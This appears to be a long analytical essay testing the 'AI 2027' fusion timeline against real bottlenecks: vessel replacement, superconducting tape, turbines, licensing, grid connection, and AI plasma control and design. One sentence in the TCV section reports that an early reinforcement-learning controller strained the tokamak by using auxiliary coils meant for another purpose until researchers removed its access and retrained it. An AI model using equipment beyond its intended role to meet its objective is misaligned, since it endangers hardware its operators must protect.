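
At ARC's estimated wall load of 3 MW/m², this gives:

| Dose at which parts are replaced | Running time between swaps | 5-week swap | 3-month swap | 6-month swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dpa | 4 months | 77% | 57% | 40% |
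| 25 dpa | 10 months | 89% | 77% | 62% |
| 50 dpa | 20 months | 94% | 87% | 77% |

Whyte and colleagues start by assuming 25 dpa and five weeks. They took the five weeks from refuelling times at fission plants, and they say there is little or no direct data on how long fusion parts will last. The replacement time must also cover warming and recooling the magnets and draining and refilling the blanket, and robots will have to do most of the work because the parts will be radioactive. They call their lifetime limit optimistic, because parts can fail from heat or repeated stress before neutrons wear them out.

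Each swap would also cost ARC about $90 million in new parts, at the $300,000 per square metre that Whyte and colleagues assume. In the ten months before each swap, ARC would sell about $290 million of electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour.

Even the worst case in the table would allow a plant to pass the one-plant test if nothing else failed. Materials testing is therefore a weak argument against a single early plant but a much stronger one against a large, reliable fleet. The 14 ARC-size plants in the 1 per cent fleet would need about 15 replacement vessels a year if each ran 89 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, the fleet would need about 31 plants, which would use about 37 replacement vessels a year.

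## Counting factory output, licences and grid connections

A fusion fleet would need replacement vessels and other parts from factories that do not exist yet. In *AI 2027*, governments get round such shortages by converting existing factories and creating special economic zones where permits do not apply. How much time this would save depends on what delays fusion plants today, and parts and grid connections delay them much more than licences do.

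### How much tape a plant needs

Compact tokamaks need a great deal of HTS tape for their magnets. On 30 September 2026 CFS ordered more than 10,000 km of it from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura for its ARC plants, the largest single order so far. CFS would not say how much tape one ARC needs, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026), but its chief scientist, Brandon Sorbom, said that SPARC contains about 1.5 billion ampere-metres, roughly half the amount in the new order.

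Ampere-metres, the length of a tape multiplied by the current it can carry, are a better measure than length alone because tapes differ in width and quality. The Fujikura order comes to about 3 billion ampere-metres, or 300 amperes per tape. Faraday Factory (2024), another Japanese manufacturer, equates 5,000 km with 1 billion, or 200 amperes per tape. *The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program* (2023) projected that CFS would buy almost 10,000 km for SPARC, which would mean only 150 amperes per tape if all of it went into the machine. These conversions are rough because the current also depends on the temperature and magnetic field at which a manufacturer measures it.

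SPARC's figure gives a way to estimate ARC's. The current needed to produce a field B at a distance R from the centre of a tokamak rises with B × R. Each loop of tape also gets longer in proportion to R if the magnets keep the same shape, so

ampere-metres of tape ∝ B R²

SPARC has a field of 12.2 tesla at 1.85 metres, and ARC is designed for 11.4 tesla at 4.6 metres. ARC should therefore need about 5.8 times as much tape, or 8.7 billion ampere-metres. With the type of tape CFS has just ordered, that is about 29,000 km, so the record order would supply roughly a third of the tape for one plant. The true requirement could easily be a third higher or lower, because the estimate ignores differences in magnet shape and safety margin.

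Published figures for other designs are similar. The German company Proxima Fusion expects to need 20,000 km of superconducting tape for its Alpha demonstrator and 40,000 km for each of its later Stellaris power plants, according to UA.News' *Proxima Fusion explores superconducting tape production in Germany*. Both are stellarators, whose magnets have a different shape from ARC's. Tokamak Energy, which is helping to design the magnets for the British prototype plant STEP, estimates that STEP will need 30,000 km. So 30,000 km seems a reasonable round figure for an ARC-size plant.

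### How many plants the tape makers could supply

More than 90 per cent of the world's fusion-grade tape comes from China and Japan (Világgazdaság's *Láthatatlan ketrec a csillagenergiának* (2026)). Shanghai Superconducting Technologies (SST) can make about 4,000 km a year of tape 12 mm wide. It is one of only two manufacturers that deliver more than 1,000 km a year, according to *Китайская SST создает первую в мире промышленную линию для выпуска 3-километровой сверхпроводящей* (2026). A new factory will add 15,000 km a year, and SST expects to reach a total of 20,000.

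Many fusion magnets use tape 4 mm wide. If the plant estimates above refer to that width, each kilometre of SST's tape counts as three. The table uses this conversion, which favours the scenario, and assumes that all other manufacturers together match SST's present capacity. It also assumes that every kilometre goes to fusion, although power cables and other magnets use the same tape.

| Supply | 4 mm tape per year | Plants per year | Time for 14 plants | Time for 140 plants |
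|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST today | 12,000 km | 0.4 | 35 years | 350 years |
| World today (assumed) | 24,000 km | 0.8 | 18 years | 175 years |
| World after announced expansions | 77,000 km | 2.6 | 5.5 years | 55 years |

The last row includes a factory that Proxima and Fujikura are considering in Lower Saxony, which could make about 5,000 km a year by 2030. It leaves out Fujikura's expansion in Japan, because the company has not said how large the expansion will be. Without the allowance for width, SST's output would fall to a third and all the waits would be much longer.

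To supply 14 plants in the 20 months between superintelligence and the end of 2029 in *AI 2027*, manufacturers would have to make about 250,000 km of superconductor a year, around ten times today's assumed output. For 140 plants, they would have to make about 100 times today's assumed output. Superconductor production has grown by a similar factor before, but over a much longer period. ITER needed about 600 tonnes of niobium-tin wire, and world output rose from under 2 tonnes a year in the early 1990s to about 100, according to *Training and Upgrading Tokamak Power Plants with Remountable Superconducting Magnets* (2022).

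SST's new factory is a better guide to how quickly capacity can grow now. Construction began on 29 June 2025, the main building was complete by 18 October 2026, and the company expects the first tape from its longest production line in the first quarter of 2027. That is about 20 months from the start of construction to the first tape, as long as the scenario's whole window, and the factory will probably need more time to reach full output.

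The price of tape is a much smaller obstacle. It fell by almost 40 per cent on average between early 2018 and mid-2021, while CFS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were buying tape for a test magnet. In the same 2022 study's calculations, making tape almost free would lower the cost of the preferred power plant only from $4.23 billion to $4.0 billion.

The raw materials for superconducting tape look manageable too. Tape makers use rare earths such as yttrium and gadolinium, and China restricted exports of both in 2025. But the superconducting layer is only about 2 micrometres thick, so 30,000 km of 4 mm tape contains roughly 1.5 tonnes of superconductor and a few hundred kilograms of rare earth. A government could stockpile enough for a fleet of reactors. Lithium-6 is a harder problem because it has almost no civilian producers.

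Car factories would be of little use for making tape. Fujikura's process uses a beam of ions to deposit a thin, precisely aligned layer on the metal, which is more like making computer chips than assembling vehicles. Robots could build new tape factories, but they would first need the specialised coating machines.

### Turbines and power electronics

A fusion plant that generates electricity from heat also needs a steam turbine. The best current figure for waiting times is for gas turbines, which take more than five years to arrive, as CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, pointed out in CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon*. Modern gas power stations usually include a steam turbine too, so demand for the two tends to rise together. If steam turbines took equally long, one ordered in April 2028 would arrive in 2033.

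Most of that wait comes from other customers' orders, so a government could shorten it by giving fusion priority. Fourteen ARC-size plants need turbines for 5.6 GW of net output, and rearranging some existing orders might free up enough. Builders could also reuse steam turbines from closing coal plants if the steam conditions were close enough. But 140 plants need 56 GW, and giving them priority for that many turbines would leave other power stations short, so the government would have to pay for new turbine factories.

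Power electronics seem easier to expand than tape or vacuum vessels, which have no comparable industry to draw on, because a robot economy could redirect the manufacturers that already make silicon carbide chips for electric cars and data centres. ARC's magnets need large pulses of current, and at about 90 plasma pulses a day the switches would go through some 33,000 cycles a year. The US Department of Commerce will give CFS $85 million, partly to develop more durable silicon carbide switches, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million in the US for fusion energy chips*. CFS says it needs better components and a more resilient supply chain before it can build dozens of plants.

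### Licences

American regulators treat a fusion machine more like a particle accelerator than a fission reactor. In January 2023 the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave its commissioners three options: reactor rules, the rules for radioactive materials, or a hybrid that would apply one or the other depending on the machine. The staff recommended the hybrid, but in April the commissioners voted unanimously for the materials rules (Pillsbury's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Unanimously Votes To Separate Fusion Energy Regulation*). Fusion companies had lobbied for this outcome.

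Congress supported the choice in a 2024 law, and the NRC published a detailed proposal on 26 February 2026, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines*. The public could comment until 27 May. Under the proposal, a company would have to describe its machine, radiation safety and emergency procedures, staff training and method of tracking radioactive material (Foley Hoag's *Fusion Update* (2026)). It would also have to submit an environmental report. The rules would limit radiation doses but let designers choose how to meet the limits. The main justification is that a fusion reaction stops when the conditions sustaining it fail, so a meltdown cannot happen.

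Many states license radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. These "Agreement States" already license some fusion machines and would continue to under the proposal, according to Foley & Lardner's *From Patchwork To Framework* (2026). Washington, where Helion is building Orion, and Virginia, where CFS plans to build ARC, are both Agreement States.

Britain made a similar choice in its Energy Act 2023, which exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need. The Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency regulate them instead. China's Atomic Energy Law, in force since January 2026, supports fusion research in general terms. The schedule for the BEST tokamak is a better indication of China's pace. Its builders expect to finish about four years after they started, so any approvals it needs have to fit within that time.

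Licensing has added little to fusion schedules so far. Helion had its state licences for Orion before it had finished designing the generator. ARC received a local conditional use permit in 2025, at least five years before its planned opening. A licensing waiver would save Orion almost no time. It would save ARC one year if Virginia's review took that long and stopped all other work, which is unlikely.

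Fusion plants that keep kilograms of tritium on site will probably receive closer scrutiny than experiments that use grams, and an early leak could turn the public against the whole industry. Waiving licensing rules would not remove that risk and might increase it.

### The grid and the buyers

Grid connection takes longer than licensing. On 28 April 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) applied to connect ARC to PJM's grid, which serves more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It was the first fusion company to apply to a major American grid operator. It can take four to six years to get from the start of PJM's studies to the first electricity (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). If the studies had begun on the day CFS applied, ARC could start selling power between spring 2030 and spring 2032, which matches its target of the early 2030s. But the studies may start later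 because PJM has a large backlog, according to CNA's *Commonwealth becomes first fusion energy firm trying to connect to major US*.

The delay has little to do with fusion. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told CNN that connecting a fusion plant is not much different from connecting any other power plant, and that 400 MW is not particularly large. PJM will use computer models to test whether the grid can handle the plant, and may require new equipment.

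A project can lose its place in the queue after joining. PJM dropped a 750 MW project by the fission company Oklo from its studies, reportedly because Oklo had not shown that the plant could keep running through a sudden drop in grid voltage (Howland (2026), in *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle*). Oklo has asked the federal energy regulator to reverse the decision. The developer of a $2 billion gas plant asked to change its project because of turbine backlogs, but PJM opposed the request as unfair to other developers (Howland (2026), in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). CFS could face either problem, since it has to describe the electrical behaviour of a plant it is still designing.

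The grid application currently runs alongside other work and probably does not delay ARC much. CNA reported that CFS expected to begin construction in 2027 or perhaps late 2026. The plant is planned to open in the early 2030s, so construction and grid studies would finish at about the same time. If a superintelligence made construction much faster, the finished plant could stand idle waiting for a connection, and a waiver would then save years.

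A plant in a special economic zone could avoid the queue by supplying nearby factories directly. It would still need outside electricity to start. The 500 MW machine in the earlier worked example used about 140 MW for heating, refrigeration and pumps, so a zone without a strong grid would need gas turbines or large batteries. A fleet would require a larger network, because the 56 GW from 140 plants is almost a third of PJM's capacity of about 182 GW.

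Google has agreed to buy 200 MW from ARC, half the plant's output, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *What's new at CFS*. The Italian energy company Eni became the second customer in September 2025. These contracts show that large companies want the electricity, but they are no evidence that the plant will work. Their main value is probably financial. By September 2026 CFS had raised $4 billion, roughly what the 2022 study estimated for a single power plant, and that money also has to pay for SPARC.

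Mumgaard said that CFS was placing orders so that it could go ahead with ARC as soon as SPARC passes a gain of 1 (Soha's *Thế giới chao đảo vì đơn hàng dài kỷ lục 10.000km*). Sorbom expects deliveries of the Fujikura tape to begin within one to two years, about when CFS hopes to reach that result. CFS is therefore taking a modest financial risk to save time, and a government in a hurry could do the same on a much larger scale.

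### What was quick about Colossus

*AI 2027* uses Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, as its main real-world example of fast construction, but heavily discounts the claim that it took a tenth of the usual time. Elon Musk's xAI built the first system in 122 days and doubled it in about 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*.

The discount was justified. Other large AI clusters took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, which makes Colossus about 3.7 times as fast. Compared with the 18 to 24 months Musk was first quoted (Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*), it was 4.5 to 6 times as fast. This is still remarkable, and human managers achieved it without superintelligent help, which makes the scenario's assumption that factories could convert five times as fast as in the Second World War look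 less extravagant.

The fastest part was installing the computers. Lockwood reports that, by Nvidia's account, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The blog post *The Factory That Changed Everything*, by infrastructureresearch, says that xAI built its own substation in 97 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for the local utility. If that is right, xAI saved time mainly by spending its own money instead of waiting for the utility.

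But several slow steps were finished before the 122 days began. xAI used a closed Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up a building. Nvidia's suppliers had made the chips in factories that took years to build. The site had only 15 MW of power at first, and xAI made up much of the shortfall with portable gas turbines that other companies had already built. In May 2025 an environmental group photographed 35 of these turbines at the site.

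Scientific American reported that xAI again brought in gas turbines at its next site, Colossus 2, because the grid could not supply enough power in time. According to the same blog post, Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for the project in March 2026, and 27 temporary ones were already running outside that permit. Neighbours have complained about the noise. A special economic zone would let builders do this everywhere, with the same drawbacks for people living nearby.

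Fusion builders could copy some of this by putting up a substation in months, reusing an old power station's site and paying for earlier delivery of a turbine. But no supplier keeps vacuum vessels in stock, and a tokamak hall needs thick shielding that an old appliance factory does not have. A leak in one weld of a vacuum vessel can also stop the whole machine, whereas the other computer racks in a data centre can keep working when one fails. Fusion builders would gain most from Colossus-style management once factories were making standard parts, which is closer to the tenth plant than the first.

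Tape factories are a better test of the comparison because companies already know how to build them. At four to six times the normal speed, a factory like SST's would take three to five months instead of 20. If it took five, and a fusion plant opened a year after receiving the last of its tape, which would be quick by SPARC's standards, three of the scenario's 20 months would be left for making tape. Even at full output from the first day, supplying 14 plants would take about 37 factories of SST's size, and supplying 140 would take about 370. Halving the year of assembly would reduce these numbers to about 12 and 124, but robots would still have to equip all the factories before any magnet was ready.

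## Which parts of fusion research AI speeds up

Better ideas do little to shorten the wait for turbines or superconducting tape, but they could do more to speed up the research that has to succeed before anyone builds a fleet of fusion plants. AI already contributes to some of that research. Its best-tested results are in controlling plasmas on existing tokamaks. In the design of fusion machines, most results come from simulations, and the best-known industrial projects have only been announced.

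### Shaping a plasma on TCV

Tokamak operators use magnetic coils to hold the plasma in a chosen shape. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better but drifts up or down more easily, so the coils have to correct its position thousands of times a second. Engineers normally calculate the coil currents in advance, then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape. They must redo much of this work for each new shape.

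Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these loops with a single neural network. The team came from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, whose TCV tokamak has 19 control coils. Every tenth of a millisecond, the network receives 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field, 19 of the coil currents and one of the difference between two of those currents. It also receives targets, including the plasma current and up to 32 points on the desired boundary. It then sets a voltage for each coil. The calculation must finish within 50 microseconds, so the network has to be small, with about 266,000 adjustable numbers.

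The network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. It practised in a simulator that balanced the magnetic forces against the plasma's pressure and tracked the currents in the coils and the vessel, but did not model how heat moves through the plasma. At each step the network received a score between 0 and 1 for how close it came to the targets, and a large penalty if the plasma crossed a forbidden limit. A larger network, used only in training, learned to predict the future score of each action and guided the small one. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training usually took one to three days.

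On the real machine, a conventional controller formed each plasma and then handed it to the network, which the team did not tune further. In the basic test, which lasted about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in a plasma current of up to 150 kiloamperes, and 0.75 centimetres in the position of the plasma's boundary. The team had aimed for an accuracy of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The same method produced several unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, which the network held for 0.2 seconds.

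The simulator still needed data from TCV. The team measured the delays and noise in the sensors and the delay and offset in the power supplies. They took the likely range of plasma conditions from past experiments and started each simulated run from a state reconstructed from a real one. TCV's power supplies could also stick at zero output when a coil's current changed direction, which could not be predicted from plasma theory, so the team had to penalise currents near zero during training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early controller that kept a plasma stable for two seconds but strained the machine by using auxiliary coils meant for another purpose. The researchers removed its access to those coils and retrained it.

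TCV's archive could not have replaced the simulator, because different coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape and the archive held little or nothing about shapes nobody had tried.

On TCV, AI mainly saved engineers' time. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably have held the twin plasmas too, with much more work. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) says that classical control has largely solved fast magnetic stabilisation, and that many of the open control problems involve temperature, density and the instabilities that depend on them. Saving design time is valuable, but the TCV work did not remove an obstacle to building a power plant.

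Later work has sped up training and applied the method to other machines. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues improved shape accuracy by up to 65 per cent in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks at least threefold. New experiments on TCV supported these results. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) reports tests on DIII-D, an American tokamak about twice as wide as TCV, where a trained controller moved the plasma's centre and the lower edge of its boundary with errors of a few centimetres. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applies the method to a more compact type of machine.

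### Avoiding instabilities on DIII-D

The tearing instability is the leading cause of sudden plasma disruptions. Magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and rejoin to form islands, which can grow, stop rotating and end the discharge. Exact calculations of when this will happen are too slow to use during an experiment, so *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on past DIII-D discharges to forecast it. Given the state of the plasma and the planned control settings, the network estimates the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds later on a scale from 0 to 1.

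This forecaster then served as the simulator for training a controller. The controller sees the plasma's density, temperature, rotation, pressure and magnetic twist at 33 points from the centre to the edge. It sets the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. Its score is

score = β_N if T < k, and k − T otherwise

where β_N is a normalised measure of plasma pressure, T is the forecast likelihood of tearing and k is the highest likelihood that the team accepts. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure until the risk gets close to k.

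In the experiments, the plasma under a conventional controller aiming for a β_N of 2.3 began tearing after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. AI controllers with k set to 0.5 and 0.7 sustained the plasma until the planned end. With k at 0.2, the most cautious setting, the plasma disrupted. The forecaster predicted the instability 300 milliseconds ahead, but the beam power was already at a minimum that the operators had set and that was not included in the training.

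Before the AI took over in that session, all but one of the discharges disrupted. Afterwards only two did, one of them after an unrelated loss of plasma current. This is good evidence that the controller helped, but it comes from a handful of discharges in one session, and Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They also report that the controller reduced the risk in 98.6 per cent of unstable cases, but that figure is based on the forecaster's predictions for 1,000 samples, not on measurements.

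Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) built PACMAN, a common framework for running several such models, and described five experiments with it in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. The table combines their calculation times with the control cycles that Chen and colleagues list, which show how often each system can act.

| Task | What the software adjusts | Calculation time | Control cycle |
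|---|---|---|---|
| Raising pressure and forming an insulating layer inside the plasma | Beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Avoiding tearing | Aim of the microwaves | 0.6 ms | under 10 ms |
| Forecasting bursts at the plasma's edge | Nothing, it only warns | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
| Calming waves that fast ions drive | Beams | 0.65 ms | about 5 ms |
| Matching chosen density and rotation profiles | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms | 20 ms |

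In four of the five experiments, the calculation took a small part of the cycle. Much of the remaining delay comes from the equipment. Re-aiming the microwave mirrors takes about 100 milliseconds, and changing the beam power takes about 10. A more intelligent controller could start these changes earlier but could not make the equipment respond faster. Chen and colleagues note that one kind of edge burst can be forecast only about 8 milliseconds ahead, which is barely enough time to switch on the coils that suppress it.

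PACMAN also has safeguards that a power plant would probably need. It caps every command, and if two controllers issue conflicting commands, it sends neither and alerts the operators. Rothstein and colleagues admit that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

### Replacing slow simulations

Detailed plasma simulations can take days or months, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, and the physics case for ARC used about 100 large turbulence simulations. A neural network trained on the output of such simulations, often called a surrogate, can estimate their results in moments. PACMAN's whole cycle typically takes 20 milliseconds, over four million times faster than a one-day simulation, but it is used for much narrower questions.

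Some surrogates already work in real time. Chen and colleagues describe one at DIII-D that estimates the plasma's internal profiles in under 8 milliseconds, replacing a code that operators could run only after the experiment. Another calculates where microwaves will deposit their energy, but its designers trained it for one machine's mirrors.

Surrogates' errors are harder to compare than their speeds because teams test them on different machines and data. *TokaMark* (2026) presents the first large open benchmark for such models, using data from the British tokamak MAST. Errors in the input data also affect predictions. In the tearing forecasts, changing the measured electron temperature by 10 per cent shifted the predicted risk by about 10 per cent on average, and the same change in density shifted it by about 20 per cent. A surrogate also reproduces any mistakes in the code it was trained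 on, so it can speed up calculations based on known physics but cannot correct that physics.

Newer models learn directly from experiments. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (Steiner, Jalalvand and colleagues, 2026) introduces IGNITE, a model trained on about 8,600 DIII-D discharges between 2018 and 2026, or roughly 12 hours of plasma. Starting from one second of real measurements, it uses the machine's planned settings to predict the next 50 milliseconds, adds the prediction to its record and repeats until the discharge ends. It can also write the settings from a plain-language description. Earlier models of this kind, built on data from tokamaks in Britain, South Korea and China, predicted at most a tenth of a second ahead.

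If IGNITE is accurate, physicists could try an experiment many times before using scarce machine time. But its developers removed disrupted discharges from its training data, so it was trained on few examples of the events operators most need to avoid. It is also too big for DIII-D's current control software, which limits a single model to about 3 megabytes.

### Industrial partnerships and public money

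In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) announced a partnership on SPARC, based on joint work begun four years earlier. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), before SPARC is fully switched on, CFS will use TORAX, Google's open-source plasma simulator, to work out how to run it efficiently. The companies will also test whether DeepMind's software can help operate the machine, building on the TCV work. CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* claims that AI has "serious potential to accelerate learning on SPARC". This is plausible, but nobody can have measured the gain because SPARC has not yet made a plasma.

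CFS is also working with Nvidia and Siemens to build a digital twin of SPARC. A digital twin is a detailed computer model that engineers keep updating to match the real machine. It can help with assembly and planning before the first pulse, but it can predict the plasma only as well as the physics models inside it, which engineers will have to correct once SPARC produces data.

Governments have paid for much of the experimental work, and AI companies would have had very little data to learn from without public machines. DIII-D belongs to the US Department of Energy's research programme, and Princeton's government-funded plasma laboratory helped to develop both PACMAN and IGNITE. The US Army partly funded *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs* (2026), which adds language models to a standard method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

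### Agents that design machines and experiments

Stellarators, which have twisted magnets, suit AI design well because engineers have to search an enormous number of possible shapes by computer. In *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization* (2026), a language model chooses which plasma shape to improve, which features to vary and what to aim for. A conventional physics code does the calculations and checks whether the result is acceptable. In one selected part of the campaign, five of the input designs and nineteen of the output designs passed the checks. The median symmetry error and the median maximum curvature also fell. This division of labour is sensible because a language model cannot get a bad design accepted by arguing for it.

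*AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (2026) gives an agent more freedom. OpenAI's programming agent Codex wrote the code that launched the simulations, set up a genetic algorithm (a search that varies the best earlier designs) and defined the score. One version of the score favours designs in which the temperature can fall more steeply from centre to edge before strong turbulence begins, and adds a penalty for missing a set target. *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization with in-the-loop finite-element calculations* (2026) extends automated design to the coils and includes finite-element calculations, which engineers use to analyse mechanical stress.

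Similar work exists for laser fusion. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes language-model agents that turn a written request into simulations, run them, analyse the results and recommend the next design. In *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026), Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues present a system that recommends experiments while human experts guide the choice. They report that it beat existing methods at increasing fusion yield.

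These agents automate work that used to take specialists weeks or months, and a superintelligence would presumably do it much better. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is therefore most convincing about design. But someone would still have to build a new stellarator to show that its design works, and its magnets might need tens of thousands of kilometres of superconducting tape unless the AI also found a design that needs much less.

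### What existing data cannot show

The largest gap is in plasmas that heat themselves. Helium nuclei from fusion would supply 67 per cent of the heating in ITER at a gain of 10, and a larger share in ARC. No magnetic machine has come close to either share.

Controllers like those on DIII-D would also have less influence over such a plasma. Nearly all of DIII-D's heating comes from outside, so cutting it by 10 per cent reduces the total by about 10 per cent. In ITER the same cut would at first reduce the total by about 3 per cent, and in ARC by about 1 per cent. Fusion heating would then fall too as the plasma cooled, but how far and how fast depends on physics that nobody has tested in a magnetic machine. The controller that calms waves on DIII-D turns down the beams, which produce the fast ions that drive the waves. In a power plant, many of the fast ions would be helium nuclei from fusion,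 and operators could not reduce their number without losing output.

Seo and colleagues add that ITER and later reactors will have different sensors and controls from DIII-D's, so researchers will have to develop controllers that work with less information and fewer options.

Data on disruptions is harder to collect, because a model usually learns to predict them from past disruptions. DIII-D carries at most 2 million amperes and can survive many disruptions, while ARC would carry 12 million and ITER 15 million. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma, so its operators cannot cause hundreds of them to train a predictor. ARC's designers expect about one a day, so ARC could collect this data sooner if its vessel withstands them as well as the designers hope.

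The plasma's edge is uncertain for a different reason. Physicists have plenty of data from existing machines but cannot fully explain them. Rothstein and colleagues used machine learning to forecast sporadic edge bursts because these are "not yet well understood" and no simple predictive model exists. Edge pressure strongly affects the gain, as Muraca and colleagues found for SPARC. The edge also depends on the state of the wall, which changes as the machine runs. Seo and colleagues list wall conditions and impurities among the unpredictable factors that can change a plasma's stability.

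### How much a more capable AI could work out in advance

Optimists can argue that physicists have used only a small part of their existing data. Steiner and colleagues say that decades of experiments have produced enormous amounts of data, much of it underexplored. IGNITE itself learned from a single machine. An AI that compared every tokamak ever built could learn how plasmas change with size, field and heating, and might find patterns that no human team has had time to look for. But physicists took 44 years to predict the jump into H-mode, and for most of that time they had examples of it but no explanation.

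The equations that govern a plasma are also known, but solving them in full takes too much computing power. An AI that found better ways to solve them could calculate how a self-heated plasma would behave before anyone made one. The TCV results offer some support for this, because the network had never controlled a real plasma before its first discharge, and the twin plasmas went beyond earlier experience.

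However, the TCV network succeeded where the physics was simple enough to simulate well. For the twin plasmas, the simulator even treated the pressure as zero. Heat loss through turbulence is much harder to simulate, and existing models' predictions of ARC's fusion power differ by hundreds of megawatts. More data from weakly heated plasmas would not necessarily show which model is right, because models that give the same results for today's machines can still give different results for ARC. A sufficiently powerful calculation could settle some of this, but it would still need data on what the wall had absorbed, how accurately workers had placed the magnets and which power supplies stick.

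A superintelligence could probably narrow the range of predictions greatly and find designs that work anywhere within it. Such a design would be a good choice for a first plant, even without certainty about the plasma. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, the plant would need a bigger margin, such as a larger machine or a lower output target, and perhaps some repairs after the first months.

The missing data would also arrive quickly once a suitable machine was running. SPARC would need about 4,300 full-length pulses to match the 12 hours of plasma that trained IGNITE, but ARC could produce that much in 13 hours of normal operation. An AI could learn from each pulse and retrain a controller before the next day's run, which might shorten the 10 to 15 years that Loarte says fusion machines need to reach near-peak performance. It could not as easily shorten the shutdowns for installing new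 hardware. The AIs of *AI 2027* could design a power plant with much more confidence in April 2028 if SPARC had already produced a plasma that mostly heats itself.

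## Calculating the earliest date for a first plant and for a fleet

If a power plant design were finished in April 2028, the time needed to get a working plant would depend on how much of the remaining work is thinking, how much is making things, and how much is waiting for physical processes that planning cannot speed up.

### The bottlenecks in one table

The table collects the limits from the earlier sections. The "least time" column gives the time needed if thinking took no time and factories, builders and utilities still worked at today's speed.

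| Bottleneck | Kind | Time today | Least time if thinking were free | Can overlap with construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a self-heating plasma and fixing the design | Cognitive, some physical time | 1 year (estimate) | 3 months | No |
| Making the parts and building the plant | Mainly fabrication | 6 years | 5 years | – |
| Bringing the plant up to net electricity | All three | 2 years (estimate) | 1 year | No |
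| Licence | Mainly cognitive | Up to a year or so | Days | Yes |
| Grid connection | Cognitive (studies), fabrication (equipment) | 4 to 6 years | 12 to 18 months for a substation | Yes |
| Steam turbine | Fabrication | About 5 years | About 5 years | Yes |
| Tape for one plant | Fabrication | 15 months of world output | The same | Yes |
| Enriched lithium for one plant | Cognitive, then fabrication | No civilian supply | Time to build a separation plant | Yes |
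| Tritium to start each further plant | Fabrication and physical | 5 months to over 2 years | About 5 months | Only after the first plants run |
| Testing a wall material to 20 dpa | Physical | 1 year, once DONES opens | 1 year | Yes, at some risk |

A company can order a turbine, stockpile tape and apply for a grid connection while it builds the plant, so the rows for those steps affect the earliest date only if the steps take longer than construction. But it cannot finalize the design before a machine like SPARC has produced data, or run the plant before finishing it. The three steps that must happen in order break down as follows, in months at today's pace.

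| Step | Thinking | Making | Physical time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from a self-heating plasma and fix the design | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Make the parts and build the plant | 12 | 54 | 6 | 72 |
| Bring the plant up to net electricity | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| All steps | 33 | 60 | 15 | 108 |

The six-year construction time matches published cost studies. *Too cheap to meter?* lists four versions of a tokamak plant from Jo and colleagues, all with six years of construction. Those figures are for later copies of a plant, so a first one could take longer. BEST's builders are allowing a little over four years, but for a smaller machine that doesn't need to sell electricity.

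The other totals, and the split between the columns, are estimates. They draw on ITER's history, where bad planning and undetected faults cost years but repairs took most of the time. Anyone who disagrees can put other numbers into the formula:

lag = thinking ÷ thinking speed-up + making ÷ making speed-up + physical time

### Three cases for a first plant

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

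- On the day superintelligence arrives, a machine like SPARC has passed a gain of 1. The plant's builder has a site and a physics design but no parts.
- Physical time is 15 months in every case. It covers three months of experimental pulses, six months for curing thick shielding concrete, testing for leaks and cooling the magnets, and six months for raising the power in steps.
- The plant's blanket uses natural lithium, and the operator buys whatever tritium it fails to breed.
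- The operator replaces the vessel every few months, so nobody waits for a neutron source to test the steel first.
- The first core works, after ordinary adjustments.
- In an emergency, builders and factories work five times as fast as today. That is roughly the speed-up xAI managed with Colossus, and it is generous for a tokamak.
- In the emergency case, the government waives permits and the grid queue and gives the plant first call on tape and turbines.

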